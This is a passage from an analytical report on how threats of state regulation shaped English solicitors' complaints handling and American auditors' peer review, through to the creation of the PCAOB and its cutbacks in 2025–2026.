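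Results were improving, as Hudson said, but the penalty concerned what the office would commit itself to in the coming year. A regulator who treats any improvement as sufficient lets the regulated body choose its own pace. Manzoor had also been fairly lenient about results. In November 2007, and again in 2008, she found that the Law Society had missed five of its 13 targets but did not fine it either time, as the New Law Journal's *Law Society escapes fine despite complaint failures* (2007) and WiredGov's *Legal Services Complaints* reported.

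In March 2009 Manzoor and the Law Society announced that the Society would spend the second penalty, £275,000, on client care rather than pay it to the Treasury. The spending would include a helpline and free advice for firms that attracted many complaints. Saggar had suggested in 2006 that the Law Society make a binding commitment to spend money on improvements instead of paying a fine, according to the Law Society Gazette.

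### Checking the before-and-after figures

Manzoor described the period as "truly a success story" in her final report, the Legal Services Complaints Commissioner's *Annual Report 2009/2010* (2010). Some of the improvements were large. Cases more than a year old fell from 1,393 in March 2004 to 119 in December 2009. The office closed 42% of cases within three months in 2003–04 and 67% in 2007–08.

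The second improvement looks bigger because it is measured from an unusually bad year. The office had closed 48% of cases within three months in 2002–03, the year before, and the gain from that level was 19 percentage points instead of 25. Nine of the 25 points came in 2004–05, before the first targets took effect in April 2005. The office may have been preparing for the targets, because Manzoor had told the Law Society in September 2004 which ones she had in mind. But it may also have been recovering from a bad year, or the caseworkers hired under the 2002 programme may have become more productive. Falconer (2003) had mentioned recent improvements in turnaround to the Law Society's Council two months before Manzoor took up the post.

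Manzoor's office counted 539 cases more than 18 months old in April 2004. The number rose slightly in her first year, to 563 at the end of March 2005, then fell to 338 in March 2006 and 39 in March 2007, a drop of 93% in two years. One chart wrongly dates the 563 cases to the end of March 2004, but a footnote in the same report and the report for 2005–06 both give March 2005.

The correct date shows that the office again improved one measure at the expense of another. In 2000 it had cleared old cases, which made it look slow. In 2004–05 it reduced the total backlog from 7,455 to 6,492 and closed new cases faster, but left the oldest waiting. Manzoor noticed this, set targets for cases at 9, 12 and 18 months, and recommended that a panel including non-lawyers examine every case older than 18 months. The panel considered 590 such cases in 2005–06, and the office closed 529 of them. This is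 better evidence for her methods than the mislabelled chart, because the number of old cases fell after she had identified the problem and required the office to address it.

The evidence on quality is more mixed. The ombudsman's approval rate rose from 62% in March 2005 to 71% in December 2009, but never reached the 75% that ministers had first demanded for 2001. The 2009 figure was only slightly higher than the 67% of 2002 and the 70% of 1996. Manzoor was also the ombudsman, so her own staff produced this score, but they do not seem to have used it to flatter her record.

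Customer satisfaction barely changed in the early years, from 60% in 2002–03 to 59% in 2003–04 and 61% in each of the next two years. The measure covered people's views of the service, not whether they had won, although the Law Society argued that the two were hard to separate. The final report does not include customer satisfaction among the achievements it charts.

Audits by Manzoor's office found greater progress. The proportion of cases with a reasonable outcome for the client rose from 74% in June 2007 to 95% in March 2009. Her staff also examined complaints from former miners whose solicitors had improperly kept part of their compensation for work-related illness. In November 2007 the complaints office awarded redress for both the deduction and the poor service in only 27% of the audited cases. The figure was 92% in a follow-up audit, dated July 2008 in the chart and October 2008 in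 the text. Manzoor had published a critical report on these complaints in January 2008, and the speed of the improvement suggests the complaints office was responding to it.

The Legal Complaints Service was also receiving a more straightforward mix of complaints, which Manzoor said allowed her to set a stricter target for speed in 2009. Simpler complaints may also explain some of the earlier gains in speed.

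The total caseload was 5,006 in December 2009, not much lower than the figure of about 5,400 at the beginning of 2001. If the figures are comparable, an unused power had once brought the caseload down nearly as low as almost six years of active regulation did. But the caseload soon rose again after the earlier reduction, whereas under Manzoor the office kept it down and also cleared its oldest cases.

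### The Clementi review and the loss of complaints

In July 2003, two months before Falconer announced that he would appoint a Commissioner, the government asked Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the regulation of all legal services. His *Review of the Regulatory Framework for Legal Services in England and Wales* (Clementi, 2004) set out three concerns. One was the handling of complaints. Another was the confusing system of oversight, in which the supervisors included a senior judge, several government departments and, for notaries, the Archbishop of Canterbury. The third was restrictions on how lawyers could organise their businesses, such as a ban on non-lawyers becoming partners in law firms.

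Poor complaints handling was therefore only one cause of the reform. In an interview for the Law Society of Scotland's *law meets its maker*, Falconer said that he had appointed the Commissioner because of concern about complaints, and distinguished this from the reasons for the Clementi review.

Clementi considered both how efficiently the existing complaints systems worked and whether consumers could ever have confidence in systems run by lawyers. The Law Society could not fully resolve the second question by improving its figures. Clementi recommended an independent Office for Legal Complaints to handle complaints about all kinds of lawyers. A new Legal Services Board would supervise the professional bodies, which could keep their regulatory powers only if they separated regulating their members from representing them. The professional bodies would also remain responsible for discipline,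 which Clementi thought worked reasonably well.

The Law Society thus stood to lose its complaints office, whereas in 1999 the government had threatened only to have a Commissioner supervise it. Barristers also stood to lose control of complaints, although ministers had never appointed a Commissioner over their professional body. The Law Society probably could not have kept its complaints work just by meeting its targets, at least after the government had accepted Clementi's argument.

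In an October 2005 policy paper, the government adopted the main proposals. In January 2006, before Parliament had received a bill, the Law Society split itself into three bodies, each with its own chief executive. The Law Society continued to represent solicitors, the Solicitors Regulation Authority took over regulation, and the Legal Complaints Service took over most complaints. The last two had their own boards.

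The Law Society made this change mainly in anticipation of the legislation, because it had little chance of preventing it. It still had a reason to act early, since separation was the condition for keeping its other regulatory powers. The new arrangement gave the complaints body some real independence. In 2008 Manzoor held the Legal Complaints Service mostly responsible for the inadequate plan, and its chairman had his own public dispute with her. But the Law Society remained legally responsible for complaints and had to pay the penalty.

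Parliament passed the Legal Services Act in October 2007. The Legal Services Board became fully operational in January 2010, and the Office for Legal Complaints planned to begin taking complaints that autumn through a new service, the Legal Ombudsman. Manzoor's office closed in March 2010.

The old complaints office continued to improve after Parliament had decided to replace it. In 2008–09 the Legal Complaints Service met seven of its eight targets, according to the Legal Services Complaints Commissioner's *Annual Report and Accounts 2008/09* (2009). If the Law Society had been improving the service only to keep control of complaints, its efforts should have weakened once the Act was passed. Easier cases may have helped, and staff and managers presumably wanted to leave a good record. But the results suggest that a regulator who set targets and checked files could maintain progress without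 any threat to take the work away.

### Did the warnings fail?

Manzoor concluded in her final report that the Law Society had not done enough to avoid the appointment of a Commissioner, despite five years' notice of the power to appoint one. She added that a significant increase in investment "only came as the Commissioner role was announced".

Events before September 2003 contradict the second claim. The Law Society had committed £10 million in 1999 and another £21 million in October 2002, eleven months before Falconer's announcement, and had added 47 caseworkers in the first half of 2003. The historical chapter of Manzoor's report describes the targets that ministers set in 2003, but omits Irvine's letter of 1999 and the fall in the backlog that followed. Manzoor had an obvious interest in crediting her office with the turnaround. She also used the report to recommend that the government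 give future regulators the power to fine, where appropriate, and the case for that power would be stronger if warnings had achieved little.

Law Society officials nevertheless admitted to some of the neglect she described. The fee for a practising certificate had fallen from £495 in 1994–95 to £430, saving each solicitor £65 a year while clients waited longer. Rose reported in *Complaints trigger 15% rise in PC fees* that the treasurer acknowledged the complaints office was underfunded in the years when solicitors paid the lower fee. In 2003 the chief executive also accepted that past under-investment had caused serious problems.

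Investment was also much higher after the Commissioner's appointment. The number of caseworkers grew from 182 in mid-2003 to 340 in 2006. The office's budget was £12.5 million for 2001 and £37 million for 2005–06, although the two figures may not cover the same work. The programme agreed in 2002 provided about £7 million a year, which would explain less than a third of the difference. Manzoor's claim would be accurate if it referred to the largest increase in investment rather than the first significant one.

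The warnings worked best when they came with a numerical target and a deadline, and even then they mainly improved the number targeted. They worked less well after ministers let the deadline pass. It is harder to judge whether a Commissioner appointed in January 2001 would have prevented the relapse. The Law Society would have faced regular audits and possible fines while its caseload was still low, but it would still have received many more complaints in 2002 than it expected. Without a similar profession that faced the same increase under an active regulator, there is no good way to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of the extra complaints.

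## How American auditors lost self-regulation after Enron

American auditors responded to threats of regulation more readily than English solicitors did. From the 1930s on, a major accounting scandal usually led to an official inquiry, and the profession usually responded with a new rule or a new body of its own. The government largely let auditors regulate themselves until 2002, when Congress created a public regulator after Enron collapsed.

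### Why payment by the client creates a conflict

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and outside investors can rarely check them. An auditor examines the accounts and the records behind them, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. That opinion is useful only if the auditor would refuse to approve misleading accounts. But the company pays the auditor, so an auditor who challenges the managers may lose a client. If the auditor gives in, investors bear most of the loss.

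This makes auditing harder to police than legal work. Clients whom a solicitor has neglected have good reason to complain, and in England thousands did. Managers who want flattering accounts will not complain about a lenient auditor, and investors may not discover the leniency until the company fails.

In 1933 Congress considered having government auditors check companies' accounts. The profession proposed that companies hire independent accountants instead. *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech by a board member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that eventually replaced self-regulation, recounts an exchange from the hearings. Senator Alben Barkley asked the profession's representative, Colonel Arthur Carter, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," said Carter. Congress accepted the proposal, which gave accountants a legally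 guaranteed market. The new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had authority over accounting rules but left accounting and auditing standards largely to the profession.

### McKesson and Robbins

The first big test came in 1938 with a fraud at McKesson and Robbins, a drug company. Its senior managers had hidden their thefts by overstating the company's inventory and the money its customers owed by about $20 million. Price Waterhouse had approved the accounts without inspecting the inventory or asking customers to confirm their debts. The firm argued that the profession considered these checks optional and that the managers had told it to skip some of them.

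In May 1939 the profession's national body adopted a report that called for both checks where the sums were significant. The SEC did not publish the findings of its inquiry until December 1940. The profession therefore changed its rules before the government required it to, and both checks are still basic parts of an audit. It is less clear how much the threat of regulation contributed. The fraud had embarrassed a leading firm and exposed an obvious gap, which the profession might have closed without an inquiry.

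The new checks did not reduce managers' influence over the audit. Price Waterhouse said that the president of McKesson and Robbins, who turned out to be at the centre of the fraud, had decided the scope of its audit. In 1941 the SEC made auditors describe the scope of their work and explain any normal procedures they had left out, but companies still hired and paid them.

### Peer review as an alternative to legislation

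The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* traces the failures that led to the 2002 reform back to 1965, when Westec, a Houston oil and mining company, collapsed. In the 1970s, the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy was the largest since the Depression, a huge fraud came to light at Equity Funding, and investigators discovered that many American companies had paid bribes abroad. The SEC examined the audit firm Peat Marwick Mitchell's work for Penn Central and four other clients, and found many signs in the firm's own working papers that these clients were deceiving investors.

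Congress then considered regulating auditors directly. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) describes two investigations from 1976. A House subcommittee under John Moss criticised the SEC's "hands-off approach", and a study for a Senate subcommittee under Lee Metcalf recommended government inspections of audit firms. The proposal did not win a majority. But in 1977 the profession's national body, now called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, set up its own system. Audit firms would examine each other's quality controls, a process that became known as peer review, under the supervision of a Public Oversight Board of outsiders. Charles Bowsher, the Board's last chairman, told the Senate in 2002 that the profession had created the system "as an alternative to legislation".

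This forestalled state regulation for 25 years. In 1977 Congress banned foreign bribery and required companies to keep accurate records, but it did not change how auditors were regulated. Some officials doubted the new system from the start. John Burton, an accounting professor who had been the SEC's chief accountant, predicted in 1978 that people would see peer review as "mutual back scratching". He also doubted that a part-time board could replace regulation by statute.

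Peer review was voluntary at first, and many firms stayed out. The larger firms wanted to make it compulsory, but small firms, for which a review was presumably a heavier burden, opposed this. After more corporate failures in the 1980s, Congress held a series of hearings, several under Representative John Dingell. The SEC threatened to start a government inspection programme if the profession kept rejecting compulsory reviews. According to Löhlein, this led the Institute to lobby its members to accept them. The members rejected the proposal once, then passed it in January 1988.

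The second vote is fairly good evidence that a threat can change a profession's decision. The SEC had said what it wanted and what it would do otherwise, and the members reversed their position before any law required them to. The profession's leaders were also open about their motive. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) quotes a former chairman of the Institute who wrote in 1989 that self-regulation "reduces unnecessary, costly governmental intervention". The hearings and the corporate failures may have changed some votes too, but the Institute's campaign was a response to the SEC.

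### How peer review worked

By 2001 about 1,200 firms belonged to the SEC Practice Section, which was part of the Institute, not the SEC. They audited some 17,000 public companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). Each firm had to undergo a peer review every three years. It could ask the Institute to appoint a review team, use an association of accounting firms or hire another firm. Firms chose the last option in 914 of the 1,001 reviews that Hilary and Lennox collected.

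The Institute did not let two firms review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no cases of this. But the reviewed firm still chose its reviewer and paid for the work, so peer review had the same conflict of interest as auditing. The largest firms also had few potential reviewers of similar size. In the 2001–02 round, Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young, and Ernst & Young reviewed McGladrey & Pullen. A firm that reviewed a rival harshly could expect another rival to review it within three years.

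Reviewers assessed a firm's system of quality control, which covered its independence from clients, its staffing, and how it decided which clients to accept, carried out audits and monitored its own work. They interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers but did not repeat the audits, so a firm could improve its result by keeping better records and coaching its staff. They also normally left out any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit or an official investigation, which made them less likely to see audits that had failed.

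A separate committee of the Institute considered lawsuits against auditors of public companies, but it did not meet the people who had done the disputed work and only occasionally read their papers. It could refer individuals to the Institute's ethics division. According to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the division generally waited two or three years for the litigation to end, because it could not compel testimony or keep its files from the opposing side in a lawsuit. Its own investigation then took about 18 months. The heaviest penalty was expulsion from the Institute, since only state boards could take away an accountant's licence.

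Firms that did badly in a peer review usually had to take corrective action. The Public Oversight Board reported that between 1978 and mid-2001 the Institute's peer review committee ordered outside oversight of a firm's internal monitoring 476 times, follow-up visits by reviewers or committee members 251 times and an early repeat review 55 times. The committee recommended sanctions against one firm that received an adverse report in 1999 and did not make the changes it had promised. The Practice Section voted to expel that firm in December 2001. Expulsion alone did not stop a firm from auditing public companies, although the SEC encouraged firms to belong to the section.

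The Public Oversight Board had five members, most of them former senior officials or business executives. Its staff examined every peer review to some extent, and the SEC could inspect the files. But the Board could not punish anyone, and its money came from dues paid by the firms it oversaw.

In its 25 years, peer review never produced an adverse or qualified report on a major accounting firm, according to the PCAOB. "Major" must mean the very largest firms, because McGladrey & Pullen, one of the seven national firms in Hilary and Lennox's data, received a modified report in the 2001–02 round. Large firms may have had better quality controls, since they could afford specialists and training. But several of them audited companies during those years whose accounts proved badly wrong, and reviewers tended to accept firms' explanations that deficiencies were isolated cases.

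### Consulting and the dispute over independence

While peer review was developing, the major firms came to depend more on work other than auditing. Auditing brought in 70% of their revenue in 1977 and only 30% in 2000, according to SEC figures cited in *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*, a speech by a PCAOB board member who had been a senior Senate lawyer when the 2002 law passed. Much of the other income came from companies that the firm did not audit, but when a client bought both services, an auditor who angered its managers could lose much more than the audit fee. Some firms also based part of their auditors' pay on how much consulting they sold.

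In 1996, Congress's audit office reported to Representative John Dingell that most firms auditing public companies had effective quality controls by then, but that the profession had not fully resolved the question of auditors' independence.

In December 1999 the SEC, under its chairman Arthur Levitt, asked the Public Oversight Board to check whether audit firms were following the rules on independence, which among other things restricted auditors' investments in their clients. The Board agreed. Two weeks later, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of these rules.

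On 3 May 2000 the Practice Section refused to pay for the Board's reviews, which were an obvious opportunity for the profession to show that it could police itself. Melvin Laird, a former Secretary of Defense, called this "the worst incident in my 17 years" on the Board. In June the five largest firms agreed with the SEC that the Board would carry out narrower reviews. The Board asked the firms for documents in July 2001 and still did not have them in January 2002.

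The SEC had more success with a rule of its own, but it too had to compromise. In November 2000 it adopted *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which updated the limits on auditors' investments in their clients and on the other services they could sell to them. The original proposal would have banned firms from designing information systems for the companies they audited or doing those companies' internal auditing, but the final rule only limited this work.

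The Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which the Board had appointed at Levitt's request, also recommended reforms in its August 2000 report. The GAO later checked what had become of the panel's recommendations on self-regulation, including the following.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Let the Board oversee auditing standards | Accepted |
| Check the largest firms every year and focus on risky areas | Tested in 2001–02, with full use planned for 2002 |
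| Restrict or supervise partners when a lawsuit raises doubts about their audits | Accepted |
| Let the Board set its own budget | Budget capped at $5.2 million a year, with some exceptions |
| Let the Board approve appointments to the main committees | Board consulted on members and asked to agree to the chairs |
| Treat the Board as the peer reviewers' main client | Rejected |

The profession accepted more checking but resisted giving outsiders control over money, appointments or the reviewers' loyalties. The budget cap may not have mattered much at first, because it was more than 50% above the Board's regular spending. But special reviews were expensive, and the firms had just shown they would use the Board's funding to stop one. Agreeing on a charter for the Board took from December 1999 to February 2001. The SEC's chief accountant at the time told the GAO that Levitt had seen the cap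 as a way to get the firms to sign.

The firms probably resisted because they thought a new law was unlikely. According to Bowsher, when the Panel reported, neither its members nor the Board expected Congress to create a statutory regulator. In the 1970s and 1980s, the profession had made concessions in response to inquiries and an explicit threat of government inspection. By 2000 the threat was less credible, and the growth of consulting had made concessions on independence far more expensive. In the basic economic model, either change would make restraint less attractive, and nothing in the record separates their effects.

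### Andersen's review and the end of the Board

In November 2001 Enron announced that it would restate its accounts for 1997 to 2000 and for the first half of 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then undergoing peer review by Deloitte & Touche, which had been due to present its conclusions less than a week later.

Deloitte extended the review by sampling audits in the Houston office, which was mainly responsible for Enron. It also examined how Andersen handled the accounting problems Enron had disclosed, such as its use of special purpose entities, separate companies that can keep debts off a balance sheet. It did not examine the Enron audits, because they were now the subject of lawsuits. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review. They agreed with Deloitte's decision to give Andersen a letter of comments and an unmodified report, which meant that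 Deloitte had found no serious weaknesses.

Deloitte seems to have followed the rules, and a system can be sound on average even if one audit fails disastrously. But investors wanted to know whether Andersen had failed at Enron, which Deloitte's review did not address, and whether Andersen's other audits had the same faults, which it addressed only in part.

By then the SEC was planning to replace the system. Its new chairman, Harvey Pitt, had represented the accounting profession as a lawyer. He met privately with the heads of the five largest firms between 4 December 2001 and 17 January 2002, when he proposed a new oversight body with a majority of public members. The Public Oversight Board had asked to take part and had been assured that it would be consulted. It learned on the day of the announcement that it would have no role under the plan.

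On 20 January the Board voted unanimously to dissolve itself, and it closed on 1 May. It compared its decision to an auditor resigning over a fundamental disagreement with a client. In March Bowsher asked the Senate to replace self-regulation with an independent body created by Congress and funded by public companies. The Board had reason to resent both the SEC and the firms, but others could check its main complaints, which concerned unpaid bills and missing documents.

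The firms gave up much of what they had defended in 2000. In early 2002 the five largest announced that they would stop providing internal auditing and certain information technology services to companies they audited. On 1 February, less than three months after Enron's announcement, the Institute said that it would not oppose a law restricting such services. The demand was much the same as in 2000, but legislation had become far more likely. The firms may also have hoped to reassure investors and clients, who had their own reasons to worry about auditors' independence after Enron.

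These concessions came too late to prevent a law. Congress had begun hearings in December 2001 and eventually heard over 150 witnesses across more than 35 days. In June 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom revealed another enormous accounting fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed on 25 July by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate.

The Act created the PCAOB to set auditing standards, inspect the auditors of public companies and punish misconduct. No more than two of its five members could be accountants, and public companies would provide most of its funding. Firms with only private clients, in which the public had less at stake, remained self-regulated through the Institute's peer review.

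### Evidence that peer review was informative

Critics of peer review in 2002 had seen what happened at Andersen, but one firm is too narrow a test of a system that produced hundreds of reports a year. Hilary and Lennox examined whether audit firms gained or lost clients in the 12 months after reviews issued between 1997 and 2003. They reasoned that companies would ignore the reports if they contained no credible information about quality. Reviewers gave 960 of the 1,001 firms an unmodified report, but 507 of those reports listed at least one significant weakness.

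| Report | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, no weaknesses | 453 | +3.5% | 13% | 6% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% | 14% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 5% | 29% |

A firm whose report listed no weaknesses was no more likely to gain clients than a firm whose report listed a few, at least before adjusting for firm size and other differences, but it was less likely to lose them. The relationship between reports and client changes held after those adjustments.

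Two tests by Hilary and Lennox suggest that the reports contained new information, and that companies were not just leaving firms they already knew to be poor. First, the reports had no relationship with client changes in the year before publication. Second, Hilary and Lennox divided the weaknesses into those that clients could probably have noticed for themselves and those they could not. Only the hidden weaknesses predicted client changes, although Hilary and Lennox made this division by judgement.

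Client choices are still an indirect measure of audit quality, because a company may prefer a lenient auditor. Hilary and Lennox therefore also looked at firms whose clients had faced SEC action over misleading accounts, and found that these firms were less likely to have received a report free of weaknesses. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, tested quality more directly with data from an insurer of audit firms, and found that the weaknesses identified in peer reviews helped to predict claims of negligence. Lennox and Pittman (2010) show that the new regulator, the PCAOB, used the peer review reports to target weaker firms in its first round of inspections.

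This evidence suggests that peer review was more than an exchange of favors between firms. More than half of the firms in Hilary and Lennox's sample received some criticism, and none disputed it in their formal replies. Peer review also seems to have improved audits somewhat. Löhlein reviewed 47 studies of peer review and public inspection and concludes that both are associated with better audit quality, although outsiders do not seem to find the reports very useful for making decisions.

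The studies contain much less evidence about the firms that mattered most to investors. Half of the firms in Hilary and Lennox's sample had at most one public company as a client, and only seven were national firms. Andersen was not among them, because its review ended as the Enron scandal was breaking. The review system could therefore have been good at finding careless work in small firms while missing problems in the firms that audited most large companies.

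How firms chose their reviewers also affected the results. Reviewers were more lenient towards firms that did not compete with them, and the few teams appointed by the Institute were stricter than other teams. A firm could therefore improve its chances of a favourable report by hiring a reviewer from a distant city. Clients may have read some reports as evidence of quality when the reports partly reflected the choice of reviewer.

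### What the threats changed

The profession made several changes before any law required them, and the timing and its leaders' own statements connect the most important ones to threats of regulation. It introduced peer review and the Public Oversight Board after the inquiries of 1976, and made review compulsory after the SEC threatened government inspections. These changes were more than symbolic, since reviewers found real weaknesses and the Institute made firms correct many of them.

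In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a self-regulator does just enough to keep the government out. The American system did roughly that for 25 years, but the officials it had to satisfy could see only that reviews were taking place and could not easily judge how good the audits were. Van Koten's concern about announced policies also applies here. Outsiders could read every published report, but when the Board tried to look further into the firms' independence, the firms withheld funding and then documents.

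The threats did much less to change auditors' incentives. Companies still paid their auditors, and firms still paid their peer reviewers. The Board depended on the profession's money, and consulting made the largest firms more eager to please their clients. Officials had recognised most of these problems by 2000, but correcting them would have reduced the firms' income or control more than a new committee did.

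It is hard to say how much worse audits would have been without the threats. About one in ten public companies restated their accounts between 1997 and 2002, but stricter enforcement can uncover old errors as well as new ones. There is also no comparable group of auditors that Congress and the SEC did not threaten. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act finally ended the profession's control over its regulator's funding and restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients, but companies still paid for their own audits.

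## What changed after public bodies took over

In 2002 Congress gave a public board the job of inspecting auditors, and in 2007 Parliament voted to hand complaints about lawyers to an independent ombudsman. The results are indirect evidence of how well the earlier threats of regulation had worked. If conduct improved sharply afterward, the threats had left much room for improvement. If it did not, either the threats had already achieved most of what was possible or public control was no better than self-regulation.

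Suppose 30 in every 100 audits would have serious flaws without the threat of state regulation, 25 with the threat, and 15 under public inspection. A researcher who compares the years before and after the takeover will find 10 fewer flawed audits per 100. The comparison leaves out the five that the threat had already prevented, because nobody observed the profession without the threat.

Comparing conduct before and after a public takeover is difficult because governments usually take over after a scandal, and the law that creates a regulator tends to change other things too. A new inspector may also check more closely than the old one, so recorded faults can rise even as conduct improves.

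### How investors responded to inspected audits

The PCAOB, the board Congress created, began inspecting audit firms in 2003. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, a working paper revised and published in 2020, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) examined whether investors trusted company accounts more after inspections began. A company's share price usually rises when its profits beat analysts' forecasts, and it should rise further if investors believe the figures. The economists therefore measured how far prices moved over three days for a given earnings surprise.

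Inspections began at different times for different auditors. The four largest firms had limited inspections in 2003, and all auditors with more than 100 public clients had full inspections from 2004. Smaller auditors were inspected every three years, so the first round took until about 2006. To study the large auditors, Gipper and colleagues compared 4,289 American companies with 579 foreign companies that were also listed in the United States but had auditors outside the early inspections. The foreign companies faced the same American market and many of the same new laws.

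Before inspections, an earnings surprise of 1% moved the share price by 3.7%. Afterwards, on the most cautious estimate, it moved the price by about 4.4%, nearly a fifth more. The two groups had followed similar paths before the inspections. The change was not statistically significant after the limited inspections of 2003 and became clear only after the full inspections of 2004.

The test on small auditors used only American companies and compared those whose auditors had been inspected with those whose auditors were still waiting for an inspection. The response rose to about 4.7%. This result is less secure because the sample was small and the estimate was no longer statistically significant when the model allowed for lasting differences between companies.

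Two other possible explanations for investors' renewed trust fit the results less well. One is that companies worked harder to reassure investors after Enron, but the increase was no larger among former clients of Arthur Andersen, which had the most reason to do so. The other is that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required many companies to have their internal controls audited, but the increase was larger among companies without such an audit. Two of the three economists had worked with the PCAOB, as a research fellow and an adviser, although it did not fund the study.

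These results suggest that peer review had left room for improvement despite decades of threats, but they do not establish that only a public body could have made the improvements. Gipper and colleagues point out that thorough reform of peer review might also have raised confidence. They did not measure what inspections cost.

They also saw little sign that auditors had improved before the inspectors arrived, since inspectors kept finding many serious deficiencies even late in the rollout, when inspection was certain. Auditors could still have made some preparations, though, because nobody knows how many deficiencies the inspectors would have found without them.

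In the first limited inspections, inspectors criticized the quality controls of all four of the largest firms. Peer reviewers had never given a major firm an adverse or qualified report. The contrast is a little unfair to the peer reviewers, who could list weaknesses in an otherwise clean report. Löhlein makes a similar point about a study that found inspectors tougher than peer reviewers, noting that the result depends on which peer review reports are used in the comparison.

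### Whether the audits improved

Investors can be wrong about audit quality, so evidence on what auditors did is also useful. Every foreign auditor of an SEC-registered company was supposed to be open to American inspection, but some foreign governments refused to let inspectors examine their auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, used these refusals to study auditors' behavior.

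Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client might not survive, than auditors who were not. They also reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls more often, and their clients manipulated reported earnings less. The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before the inspection programme existed. The effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

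Auditors might issue more warnings because they have become too pessimistic, as credit rating agencies did when Congress made it easier to punish them for optimism. But earnings manipulation also fell, and an auditor can't achieve that just by adding a warning to the report, so pessimism is less likely to be the whole explanation. Countries that shut out American inspectors may also have differed from the rest in ways that mattered only later.

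*Blind Spots*, a conference paper with the same design, describes access as "akin to the threat of inspection". If that is right, a threat did improve conduct here. But it was a threat to inspect particular firms under a system that already existed and needed no new legislation. That is very different from a warning that Congress might one day create an inspector.

Other studies in Löhlein's review mostly reached similar conclusions. Carcello and colleagues found that after each of the first two inspections of the four largest firms, the firms' clients made less use of the accounting adjustments that managers can exploit to make profits look better. Gramling and colleagues found that small auditors criticised by inspectors became more likely to warn about clients in financial distress, whereas Gunny and Zhang found no link between inspection results and such warnings. In surveys, large firms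 tended to agree that inspections had improved audits, but small firms tended to disagree.

Part of the improvement came from weaker firms leaving the market. Löhlein reports that DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that almost half of small audit firms left between 2002 and 2004. Those firms were of lower quality on average, judging by how many weaknesses reviewers had found, how severe the weaknesses were, and how readily the firms issued going-concern warnings. Average audit quality can therefore improve even if the remaining firms change nothing.

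Full inspections of small firms began only in 2004, so many of the firms that left must have done so in anticipation. They knew that inspection was coming and that they could avoid it by giving up public clients. Congress had already passed the law, so they were not trying to forestall it. The same firms had stayed for years under peer review and recurrent threats from Washington, which suggests that the certainty of inspection led them to leave when the mere possibility had not. The Act raised the cost of auditing public companies in other ways, and some firms may have left for that reason.

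### Why the new reports told clients less

In one respect, public inspection seems to have been worse than the profession's own peer review, because companies choosing an auditor learned less from it. Under peer review, audit firms with good reports tended to gain clients and those with bad reports tended to lose them. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found no such relationship for the PCAOB's reports on small auditors.

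The design of the reports plausibly explains the difference. Peer reviewers gave each firm an overall verdict, but the PCAOB did not. It also kept criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixed the problems within 12 months. This encouraged firms to fix problems quickly, but it hid from clients the kind of weakness that had best predicted their choices under peer review. Löhlein also suggests that reports issued only every three years may be too old to be useful, but this cannot explain the difference because peer review ran on the same cycle.

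Later research contradicts Lennox and Pittman. Daugherty and colleagues found that clients were more likely to dismiss auditors whose reports listed deficiencies and to replace them with auditors whose reports were clean. Abbott and colleagues found more dismissals where inspectors had identified departures from accounting rules. The findings conflict partly because the reports carry no grades, so researchers must devise their own. Some count every deficiency equally, and others count only the severe ones.

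Lennox and Pittman's finding, even if correct, is compatible with investors' stronger response to earnings. Inspections may raise the general standard of audits, so that investors trust them more, while clients still cannot tell which small auditor is better. A profession's own system may rank its weaker members well, as peer review apparently did, without putting much pressure on its leading firms.

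### The regulator since 2025

The PCAOB has itself come under threat. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have transferred the PCAOB's work to the SEC within a year of enactment, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in Senate* (2025). In June the Senate's parliamentarian, an official who interprets its rules, decided that the provision changed policy and not just the budget. The Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* explains that the provision would therefore have needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority. The Senate removed it from the bill.

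The SEC could change the PCAOB's direction without a new law because it appoints the board and approves the budget. PCAOB chair Erica Williams resigned in July 2025 at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* projected that staff would fall from 864 to 817. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reported that Atkins described the cuts as "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms.

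Demetrios Logothetis became chairman in February 2026. Under him, the board has proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still clear (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC agrees, the budget will have fallen by about 12% in two years.

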